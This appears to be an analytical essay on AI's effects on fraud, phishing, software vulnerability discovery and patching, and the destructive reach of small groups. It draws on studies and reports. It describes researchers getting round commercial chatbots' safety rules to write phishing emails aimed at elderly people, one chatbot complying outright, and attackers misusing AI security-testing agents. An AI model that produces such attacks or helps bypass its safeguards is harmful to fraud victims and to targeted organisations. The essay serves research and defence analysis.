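Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than fraud complaints can. In late 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Only 12 per cent of those who received generic emails clicked on a link, compared with 54 per cent of those who received emails that an AI system had researched and tailored without human help. Emails written by human experts also had a click rate of 54 per cent. Far fewer people would go on to lose money, however, because clicking is only the first step.

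Older people might be easier to deceive. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them one to three AI-written phishing emails. About 11 per cent of the volunteers clicked on a link. The researchers generated the emails by bypassing the safety rules of commercial chatbots, though in one case Meta's chatbot wrote the email without refusing, even though the request stated its malicious purpose. The volunteers received no human-written emails, so the study shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not how it compares with phishing written by humans.

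*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares AI-written emails that drew on public social media posts with real phishing emails from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. A different group of people rated each set, and the AI-written emails were rated more realistic and less suspicious. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personal ones tended to draw less suspicion, with a correlation of −0.49. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

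The people who saw the AI-written emails knew slightly less about phishing, which may explain a little of the difference. A more important problem is that the AI-written emails were tailored and the real ones may have been mass-produced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of tailoring. A patient human could probably have produced the same effect, as the experts did in the 2024 experiment, so AI matters here mainly because it lowers the cost of tailoring.

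Voices are harder to test. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), volunteers listened to the openings of scam calls, some with human voices and some with synthetic ones. For ethical reasons, the researchers told them in advance that some voices were synthetic, and the clips ended before any request for money. Such a test can measure whether attentive people recognise a synthetic voice, but it is much less informative about how a grandmother would respond to what sounds like her grandson crying in a police station. The FBI puts losses from such "distress" scams, in which fraudsters may clone a relative's voice, at just over $5 million in 2025. That is a tiny part of the total, though again it includes only losses that victims noticed and reported.

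### How far criminals have taken up AI

These experiments show what competent researchers can do with AI, but ordinary criminals seem to have done less with it so far. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels. They found early use of AI in social media bots, romance scams, approach emails and manipulation of search results, all of which criminals had already largely automated. But they found little evidence that AI had helped unskilled people become cybercriminals. Beginners got more use out of ready-made programs than out of AI, and they valued the company of other hackers as much as the technical knowledge. The safety rules of commercial AI models also seemed to hold criminals back, which is surprising given how easily the researchers in California got around them.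 Many criminals may not think bypassing the rules is worth the trouble.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied only fraud. They collected about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Discussion of AI was common in the communities where people share knowledge and techniques, but largely absent from those concerned with forging documents, exploiting bank accounts and laundering money.

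This fits the example with the $180 collection cost. AI makes the message cheap, but the fraudster still needs an account to receive the money and someone willing to risk arrest by moving it. The evidence is indirect, because people can use a tool without discussing it. The communities for the later stages are also small. The one on laundering had 1,626 posts, compared with 31,133 in the general fraud community.

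Both studies probably miss the most important users. Hughes and colleagues excluded organised crime groups, and the gangs that run scam compounds have little reason to ask for advice on a public forum. The FBI reports that investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of different conversations. The Dread posts also end in January 2026, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

More people could also turn to cybercrime. In *Why Aren't Things Worse?*, Miessler (2026) asks what would happen if AI made it 20 times easier to commit cybercrime without getting caught just as companies stopped hiring junior programmers. He offers no data, but the evidence on wages and crime gives some reason to worry. An unemployed programmer has less to lose by turning to fraud, and AI reduces the time and risk involved.

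### What defences have achieved

Authentication is among the best-measured defences. In 2019 Google and researchers from two American universities reported that an extra login check using a code sent by text message blocked all account takeover attempts by automated programs, 96 per cent of mass phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones. This supports Herley's distinction, because even a basic check defeats nearly all the attackers who treat everybody alike. It also suggests that protection will weaken if AI lets more attackers tailor their attacks to each victim. Physical security keys blocked every attack in the study, though no login check helps a victim who logs in and sends the money personally.

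Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malicious software. Tailoring by AI could also make such filters less effective, even if each message is no more persuasive, because a message that a million people have received is easier to recognise than one that differs for every recipient.

The FBI asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers that victims report quickly. In 2025 it did so in 3,900 cases, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that fraudsters had tried to steal, or 58 per cent. Freezing an account can also protect other victims. After the FBI had a bank freeze an account in March 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the bank's warning allowed the city to recall the money. But the frozen money came to only about 3 per cent of all reported losses. Most victims discover the fraud too late, or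 pay in ways that a bank can't reverse.

The FBI also looks for victims who are still paying. In 2025 it warned 3,780 people that their cryptocurrency investments were fraudulent, and 78 per cent of them had not known. It estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. That figure depends on a guess about how much more each person would have paid, but even half of it would be about $30,000 per person, and each warning may have taken little more than a phone call.

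Reimbursement works differently because the fraudster still keeps the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This reduces fraud only if it leads banks to stop more payments. Total fraud in the crime survey has risen since then, but that is weak evidence against the rule, because the survey also counts victims who were refunded, and many of its frauds involve cards, which the rule does not cover.

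Defenders can also use AI to waste fraudsters' time. Herley suggested in 2016 that fake victims would make fraud less profitable, because a scammer can't tell them from real ones. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to keep scammers talking, mainly so that researchers can study their methods. If used on a large scale, such systems might restore some of the costs that AI has removed. They would hurt a gang that employs human scammers much more than one that has also automated its conversations.

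### Whether opportunism has fallen or moved

The survey figures show that opportunistic crime against households has fallen, at least in the number of incidents, and that displacement to fraud cannot have cancelled the gains from better locks and immobilisers. Even if nobody in England and Wales had committed fraud in 1995, when theft peaked, and every fraud today replaced a theft, theft and fraud together would still have fallen from 11.6 million incidents to 7.2 million, or by 38 per cent. There was some fraud in 1995, so the true fall is larger.

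More recently, by contrast, annual thefts have fallen by about a million since 2015–16, and annual frauds have risen by about 1.1 million since 2016–17. Local thieves probably found less worth stealing, while the internet gave distant fraudsters access to the same victims. The similar numbers do not show that thieves switched to fraud. Few of the people running investment scams in Southeast Asia can be former British thieves, and many are captives forced to do the work. For the victims, though, the result is much the same as if thieves had switched.

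The harm per incident may have grown too. People over 60 who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of $38,500, far more than most burglars could take from a house. This average exaggerates the typical loss because people who lose small sums often do not complain, but 12,444 of these complainants over 60 lost more than $100,000.

Most fraudsters are still opportunists who will drop a method that stops paying. Defenders probably can't make messages more expensive anymore, but they can still make stolen money harder to collect. That affects every fraudster who wants money, whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

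## Software attacks and defences with AI on both sides

Some attackers skip the persuasion that fraud needs and look for software flaws that let them steal the data on a machine or lock its owner out. AI tools that find such flaws improved very quickly in 2026, and both attackers and defenders now use them. Software is therefore the closest thing to a real-world test of the zero-day model, in which equal growth on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

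### From finding a flaw to repairing it

A software flaw stays dangerous on each machine until it is repaired there, which takes work from several people. Somebody has to find the flaw and confirm that it is real. The company that makes the program has to write a repair, or *patch*, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the patch on each of their machines, often after trying it on a few first.

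So far AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken weeks or months to uncover. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* covers a pilot in which departments used AI models to search their public code for flaws. Staff filtered out doubtful findings, but every real flaw still had to go through the ordinary patching process.

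Nobody has automated the whole process of defence, from scanning networks to repairing them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning a national defence system called Cyber Shield. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC has set no date for it.

Releasing a patch also starts a race, because anyone can study the patch to learn about the flaw. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI tool that turns patches into attacks (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives an example from earlier in the year, when a security firm's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the public announcement one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw,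 and within seven days five more groups were.

The zero-day model omits this because it assumes that a flaw is worthless to attackers once the defender has found it. Here the defenders' discovery revealed the flaw to six groups that might never have found it themselves, and it worked against every customer who had not yet installed the patch.

The danger depends on how quickly an organisation installs patches compared with how quickly attackers can use the flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites research from 2017 in which turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited severe flaws within three days on average, as Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Rapid7's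 average covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, but they give a rough idea of the effect:

| Time the organisation takes to install a patch | Days exposed if attackers need 21 days | Days exposed if attackers need 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 11 |
| 30 days | 9 | 27 |

The increase in attack speed does not affect an organisation that patches in two days, but one that takes two weeks is no longer safe from this kind of attack. Moorhouse's example of the slow approval is similar.

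### Record numbers of patches

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that AI systems have found software flaws faster than companies and governments can repair them since Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The article is mainly a collection of names for this flood of discoveries, and Hendrix and Faler found at least 25.

Security researchers give each publicly known flaw a number in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. The 2026 total grew faster than experts expected; in late September, Greig reported that they were projecting 96,000 for the whole year.

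Microsoft's monthly releases grew even faster, from about 100 flaws a month before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research group Talos.

Much of the increase comes from AI finding flaws that were already in old code, so it doesn't mean that software suddenly got worse. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5 per cent, so Anthropic's programme explains very little of the increase. Many researchers and firms are searching with many different tools.

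If the surge comes mainly from old flaws, it should end once searchers have worked through the old code. Talos expects this to happen, and in early November Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs that the number of patches had peaked. An end to the surge would be good news, since the model predicts that defenders gain the advantage once they can find most of the flaws. But Microsoft's total rose 45 per cent from September to October, so not everyone had reached the peak. A fall in the numbers could also mean that the people who review reports are overwhelmed.

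### What attackers have done with the flaws

Most disclosed software flaws never hurt anyone. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists the ones that attackers are known to have used, and Google and VulnCheck keep their own lists. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts the additions to CISA's list, and Greig gives Google's figures.

| | 2026 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disclosed flaws | 100,222 by 13 November | 48,150 | +108% |
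| Exploited flaws, CISA's list | 324 by 27 November | 224 | +45% |
| Exploited flaws, Google's count | 141 in eight months | 127 in twelve months | +67% in the monthly rate |

Both counts of exploited flaws grew substantially, though less than disclosures did. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, also cites Google and reports that exploitation grew by almost 100 per cent, probably using a different comparison period.

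According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. But the total number of flaws has doubled, so attackers exploit twice as many, roughly 1,400 instead of 670. The same company found in July that attackers had exploited only 1 per cent of the flaws that AI had discovered, and one of its researchers concluded that AI was then helping research more than exploitation, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

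Microsoft's numbers look better still. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that attackers had used three of the 975 flaws in the company's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's. But Talos gave the October figure on the day the patches came out, so it includes only flaws that attackers were using before there was a patch and misses any exploitation afterwards. That omission matters because Google attributes this year's growth in exploitation to attackers quickly using high-risk flaws, not to a flood of new zero-days.

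The number of exploited flaws also differs from the number of attacks, since criminals can use one flaw against a single bank or ten thousand small firms. As of 22 September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Two months later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers had used software agents built for authorised security testing to hit organisations in several sectors.

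The September position is therefore out of date, but the size of the rise is hard to judge. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. That probably understates AI's role, because an attacker can use AI to prepare an attack without leaving any sign of it. But the agents in the NCSC's cases are noisy and easy to detect, so attacks by such agents may be overrepresented among the attacks people recognise.

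Nearly everyone who publishes such figures has something to sell. Rapid7 and Cisco sell defences, and the Talos post recommends two Cisco products for the period between disclosure and patching. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, and that information is worth more if most flaws are harmless. Anthropic's models find flaws, and its deputy head of information security warned in November that there would be too little time to patch critical infrastructure. I trust the direction of these figures more than their size, because companies with different interests all report more exploitation than last year.

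### Why attackers may be able to use AI more freely

In the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

An attacker can tell at once whether an attack has worked, and automated tools do well when success is that clear. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet week may mean that the defences held or that nobody tried them. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose attempt fails tries something else, but a defender's AI agent that installs a bad patch or blocks the wrong traffic can shut down the business it was protecting. Chismon writes that some board members would see little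 difference between an attack and a botched defence, and he concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Events in November gave this some support. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had outages within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests the rush to patch was itself breaking systems.

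Chismon's argument is strongest for the last step of the chain, changing a system that people are using, and weaker for the first, finding flaws. A software company that searches its own code can work on a copy, where a false alarm wastes only some time, and it can usually test whether a flaw is real. That would explain why defenders broke records for finding flaws while struggling to install the patches. Chismon also thinks defenders can use AI safely for some tasks, such as summarising reports about threats, and suggests judging each use by factors such as how predictable and reversible it is. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote with the NCSC, describes large possible gains in strengthening systems and detecting threats.

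Lohn had already listed two of Chismon's points among the arguments for an attacker's advantage, that defence has to be reliable and that it involves more bureaucracy. Lohn also listed arguments for defenders, including that attacks take time and that defenders can watch their own networks. AI has weakened the argument about time, since the agents in the NCSC's cases work faster than people. Those agents are also noisy, which has made watching networks more useful, although the NCSC warns that later versions may be quieter.

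Lohn concludes that AI will help defenders in some ways, hurt them in others and leave some things unchanged. The article lists 44 expected effects. They include more products to defend, and more complex ones, but also help in designing products with fewer flaws.

### A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders

If approval requirements and caution hold defenders back, defenders should do better where nobody has to approve anything. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches with no approval step on a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams were given identical machines with security flaws, and each had 15 minutes to protect its own machine while trying to break into the other team's. Each team had one AI agent attacking and another defending, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.

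With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. The result depended on what counted as a successful defence:

| Outcome | Number out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender did so and all services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

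Defenders had a clear lead on the easiest measure. That lead disappeared when they also had to keep the services running, because a service went down at some point in 14 of the 25 cases where a defender repaired something. On the two stricter measures, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant, but with only 46 attempts on each side, either could still have a real advantage.

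The strictest measure understates how well defenders did. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of those count as complete defences. In the other 26, the defender had repaired nothing or a service had gone down. An owner would probably accept that result for a day, but not for a year of repeated attacks.

Losing services also decided more matches than breaking in did. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. The winner captured prize files in only three of the other 11, so the remaining eight went to the team that kept its services running better. This fits Chismon's point about the harm a mistaken defence can do, even though no manager was involved.

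Defenders had one advantage in the contest: they started with full control of their machine, while attackers had only its address. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the tool they tested, and they end by urging defenders to adopt tools like it. The contest also used Claude Sonnet 4, which is far behind the models of late 2026. The lasting lesson is that a test that counts only patches will favour defenders more than one that also counts the damage patches do.

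### Organisations that patch late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, argues that debates about the offense-defense balance mostly describe companies like Google, which can afford to invest in defence and do. Murphy and Stone are more worried about what they call *trailing-edge organisations*, which run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

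Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), so taking two weeks to patch is now slow.

Many of these firms may have been sensible to neglect security. There were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, and people with the skills could often earn a good living in legal software jobs. The police also caught some of those who did serious damage, partly because people leave traces of their habits in the attacks they write. A small manufacturer could reasonably expect not to be attacked. If it was, customers whose data leaked would suffer much of the harm.

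Murphy and Stone expect AI to undermine this in two ways. Cheaper attacks make more firms worth attacking, as cheaper messages do in fraud, and faster attacks leave less time to patch. They also expect many firms to spend more on defence only after an attack has hurt them. An attack that an AI agent plans and runs may also leave fewer traces of the person behind it, which would lower their risk of arrest.

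The NCSC's findings in November match the first prediction well. None of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploiting were new. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said attackers could now find and exploit, on a large scale, weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate. The NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

The flood of patches makes things harder for the same organisations. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws that Mythos found, but a regional hospital cannot do that. Suppose the hospital's software has 1,000 newly disclosed flaws a month and its staff can fix 200. If attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of the flaws, only 14 matter. Fixing 200 at random would leave about 11 of the 14 open, but staff who knew which 14 mattered could fix them all with time to spare. Cornelißen therefore advises teams to patch by risk, not by a flaw's severity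 score. Nobody can predict the 14 perfectly, and attackers may start exploiting them within days. The example also overstates the work, because one update often repairs hundreds of flaws.

### Whose attacks have become easier

Whether AI has raised or lowered the effort of an attack depends on the attacker's skill and the target's defences. The evidence up to early December 2026 suggests roughly this:

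| | Well-defended target | Poorly defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled attacker | Effort still very high | Effort has fallen most |
| Skilled attacker | Effort has moved both ways | Effort was low and has fallen further |

Poorly defended organisations have lost much of the protection that came from attackers' limited time. The NCSC says that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, can now be found in minutes. AI mainly lets skilled gangs attack many more targets with the same people, and it may also spare unskilled attackers years of learning. A commentary for RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent did better than most human professionals at some kinds of authorised test attack on live business networks.

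It is less certain how many beginners have taken advantage of this. Hughes and colleagues found little evidence in criminal forums that AI had turned unskilled people into cybercriminals, so experienced attackers may have gained most so far. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that the most worrying development for now is that new actors are gaining access to potent capabilities. Lohn's account of the different kinds of attacker suggests that one reason for concern is that terrorist groups have wanted to cause disruption online but have usually lacked the technical skill.

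An unskilled attacker with an AI agent still seems to achieve little against a well-defended target. The NCSC says good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and the noise the agents make gives an alert defender a chance to stop them.

Skilled attackers have more trouble finding flaws in software that defenders have already searched with AI, but they also have better tools. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day attack tool that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google disrupted the campaign. AISI estimates that the length of cyber operation AI can reliably carry out alone doubles about every five months, which is roughly a fivefold increase in a year.

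On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which has no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice that organisations expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. That speed leaves little time for testing, which risks more outages like those in November. Exposing less partly avoids this problem, because an organisation has time to test a patch properly if outsiders can't reach the machine that needs it.

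## How much damage one person or a small group can do

Attacks on software have so far caused far more financial loss than death. The destructive-reach argument is mostly about deaths, and its first premise is that a few people can now kill more people than a small group could in the past. If so, the deadliest attacks by individuals and small groups should have become deadlier over time.

In 1875 a swindler named Alexander Keith tried to load a barrel containing a time bomb onto a steamship at Bremerhaven, Germany. He planned to sink the ship at sea and collect the insurance. The barrel exploded on the quay and killed about 80 people. No lone gunman has killed as many since, although guns have improved greatly.

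### Death tolls by weapon

The table lists some of the deadliest attacks of each kind, so it gives an idea of how many people each method can kill rather than how many it usually kills. The figures exclude attackers' deaths.

| Attack | Means | Attackers | Victims killed | Killed per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremerhaven, 1875 | Bomb | 1 | about 80 | about 80 |
| Bath, Michigan, 1927 | Bombs | 1 | more than 40 | more than 40 |
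| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 2 | 168 | 84 |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | Hijacked airliners | 19 | 2,977 | 157 |
| Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | Fire on a train | 1 | 192 | 192 |
| Norway, 2011 | Bomb and guns | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Germanwings flight, 2015 | Airliner | 1 | 149 | 149 |
| Sagamihara, Japan, 2016 | Knives | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Nice, France, 2016 | Lorry | 1 | 86 | 86 |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Rifles | 1 | 60 | 60 |

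In the Nautilus article *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the ratio of killers to killed is falling. "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for the possible result. Kelly argues in an essay on The Technium that the ratio has hardly changed, and the last column of the table supports Kelly's view. The 1927 bombing in Michigan is still the deadliest attack on an American school, and the deadliest lone attack in the table used fire, the oldest method.

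In 2018 the economist Robin Hanson wrote in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups do more damage over time, whether with guns, bombs, germs, planes or hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups. Sandberg plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

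These death tolls are only a lower bound on how much damage one person or a small group can do. About 17,000 people were in the twin towers when the aircraft hit, and most of them got out. If the towers had fallen immediately, the same 19 men with the same weapons might have killed several times as many.

Judging from the few cases available, the damage one person or a small group can do has grown in jumps. Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, let one person bring down part of a building. Large airliners later made it possible to kill hundreds of people with one bomb, and a bomb on an Air India flight killed 329 in 1985. In 2001, hijackers used airliners themselves as weapons. Between such jumps, attackers have mostly reused earlier methods.

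The victims' surroundings matter about as much as the weapon. Most of those who died in Daegu were on a second train, which pulled in beside the burning one. Defences can also help an attacker. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after 2001 to keep hijackers out, and in 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain before flying the plane into a mountain.

Even the worst of these attacks are far from threatening civilisation. Nielsen makes this point about Anders Breivik, who killed the 77 people in Norway. People grieve and may change laws and policing, but humanity is in no danger. One person's reach has plainly grown for harm short of killing. Torres cites a man in California who tricked women and teenage girls into installing software that spied on them, then blackmailed them, all without having to go near them.

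### Cheap drones

Drones are the most likely to cause another jump in how much damage a small group can do. Torres quotes a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people release about ten million tiny armed drones from lorries outside New York. If a tenth of the drones reached a target, they would kill a million people.

No small group could make the ten million armed drones in Russell's scenario itself. At $20 each, the drones would cost $200 million, and one worker who took a minute to arm each of them would need more than 80 years of full-time work. Russell assumes that factories will produce the finished weapons by the million and sell them as guns are sold now. The scenario therefore depends mainly on whether governments allow that trade.

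Real drone attacks have been much smaller. In October 2023, drones killed at least 89 people at a military academy graduation in Homs, Syria, about as many as the lorry killed in Nice. Nobody claimed the attack. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid more than 100 small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and used them to hit bombers on their airfields. The lorries resemble Russell's, but the operation took a state agency about 18 months. Kelly expects armed drones to be able to kill hundreds, but he expects societies to restrict them before they can kill thousands, much as people keep explosives away from homes.

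### Why nuclear weapons have stayed with states

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in destructive power so far, and no individual has ever had one. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), attributes this to luck in how the physics turned out. A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either one is hard and costs a great deal. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had them.

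The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, and secrecy about the design matters less than people tend to assume. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secret research to design a bomb, and within about three years they had a credible design, though no material to build it from. Bostrom would therefore discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because a process that used less energy or a smaller plant would make the material easier to produce.

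Someone who stole nuclear material would not have to enrich uranium. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, warn that a "half-baked terrorist" with plutonium from the former Soviet Union could plant dirty bombs in 20 huge cities. But a dirty bomb only scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it would cause panic and an expensive clean-up but kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion.

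Kelly thinks even the atomic bomb fits his rule. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and by his figures the bombs dropped on Japan killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or roughly one to three for each worker. He counts everyone who built the bomb, but his figure for September 11 leaves out the people who built the aircraft. A dozen men flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima. Stealing or misusing a finished weapon takes few people, even if developing it took many, but they still have to get past its guards and safety systems.

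### Who wants mass destruction

Most terrorists do not seem to want the highest possible death toll. In 1975 the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins wrote that terrorists want "a lot of people watching", not a lot of people dead. Later attacks led him to revise this view. Still, about half of the more than 200,000 attacks since 1970 in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database killed nobody.

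A few people want everyone dead, though nobody knows how many there are. Torres, who has studied them, lists apocalyptic believers, some radical environmentalists, people who would end all life to stop suffering, and people with private grudges against humanity, such as one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999.

Personality research gives much larger numbers. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines malevolence as a tendency to place negative value or none on other people's wellbeing. It estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect about 2 per cent of the population or more. In one set of more than 37,000 survey responses, over 16 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to suffer too.

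Two per cent of the world's population is about 160 million people, and only a tiny fraction of that number carry out mass killings in a year. Either the surveys measure something much milder than a wish to kill, or nearly everyone with that wish doesn't act on it. The essay treats malevolent people who gain power as a greater concern than lone attackers. It offers some reassurance that callousness tends to go with recklessness and a lack of long-term goals, which hinder a career. These traits would also make it harder to build a complicated weapon.

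Counting malicious people may miss much of the danger, though. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that people rarely or never do harm simply because it is bad, and that they do it as a means to something else, as a side effect or by mistake. Keith, for example, was willing to drown a shipload of strangers for the insurance money.

#### Why few capable people have tried

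Skill alone does not keep people out of terrorism. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that, among violent Islamist extremists who had gone to university, nearly half of those whose subject was known had studied engineering. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, taught mathematics at Berkeley before he spent 17 years sending and planting bombs that killed three people.

Kaczynski killed few people partly because he chose to send most of his bombs to particular people he blamed for modern technology. An ordinary gun or bomb is enough for most violent aims, including revenge and publicity. An attack that killed at random across the world would also kill the attacker's own supporters. Few people therefore have a motive to use the most destructive methods, though Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons.

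People who do have the motive can work alone or recruit accomplices, who might talk. Kelly points out that someone working alone has to test the weapon without help and without dying. Amodei's fear about AI applies here because AI could replace skilled accomplices.

### Whether access is spreading

Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that expresses the fear that more people will gain the means to cause great harm. Under his "Moore's Law for Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The name refers to Moore's law, which predicted steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

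If the intelligence needed to destroy the world fell steadily, the number of people who had enough of it would grow unevenly. Suppose the threshold is an IQ of 160 today and falls 15 points every 22 and a half years. About 250,000 people alive today would be above it, if scores follow the usual bell curve. About 11 million would be above it when it reached 145, and about 180 million when it reached 130, after 45 years. But nobody has measured the threshold or how fast it falls, and an attacker also needs things other than intelligence, such as enriched uranium for an atomic bomb.

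Persson and Savulescu argue more generally that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. Most of their readers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but hardly any will ever have the chance to save that many lives at once.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, had called this claim "manifestly absurd". He argued that someone who raises the alarm about a fire in a school can save more people in a few minutes than a gunman could kill. In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, and probably saved them all. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer can act only when many people are already in danger and the rescuer happens to be there, whereas a driver passes potential victims every day.

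They also argue that a life is like a house of cards, because a person stays alive only while many conditions hold, and removing any one of them is enough to kill. A rescuer who restores one condition still leaves the person dependent on all the others.

They have the stronger argument about opportunity, but their own example shows how little opportunity predicts. More than a billion people could drive into a crowd on any given day, and almost none do. Cars had been common for most of a century before terrorists took to using them as weapons, mainly in the 2010s. Bostrom suggests that people are more likely to choose a destructive act once it is well known, which fits both the vehicle attacks and the Kia thefts.

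### Attackers who consulted AI

A chatbot could enable more people to carry out attacks by explaining what they do not know. *Uplift* measures this effect as the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with their chance using previously available tools. There is little sign of uplift in the known cases so far.

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the vehicle exploded. The blast injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and that they knew of no earlier US case of someone using it to help build an explosive device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information along with warnings. He also had his military training to draw on.

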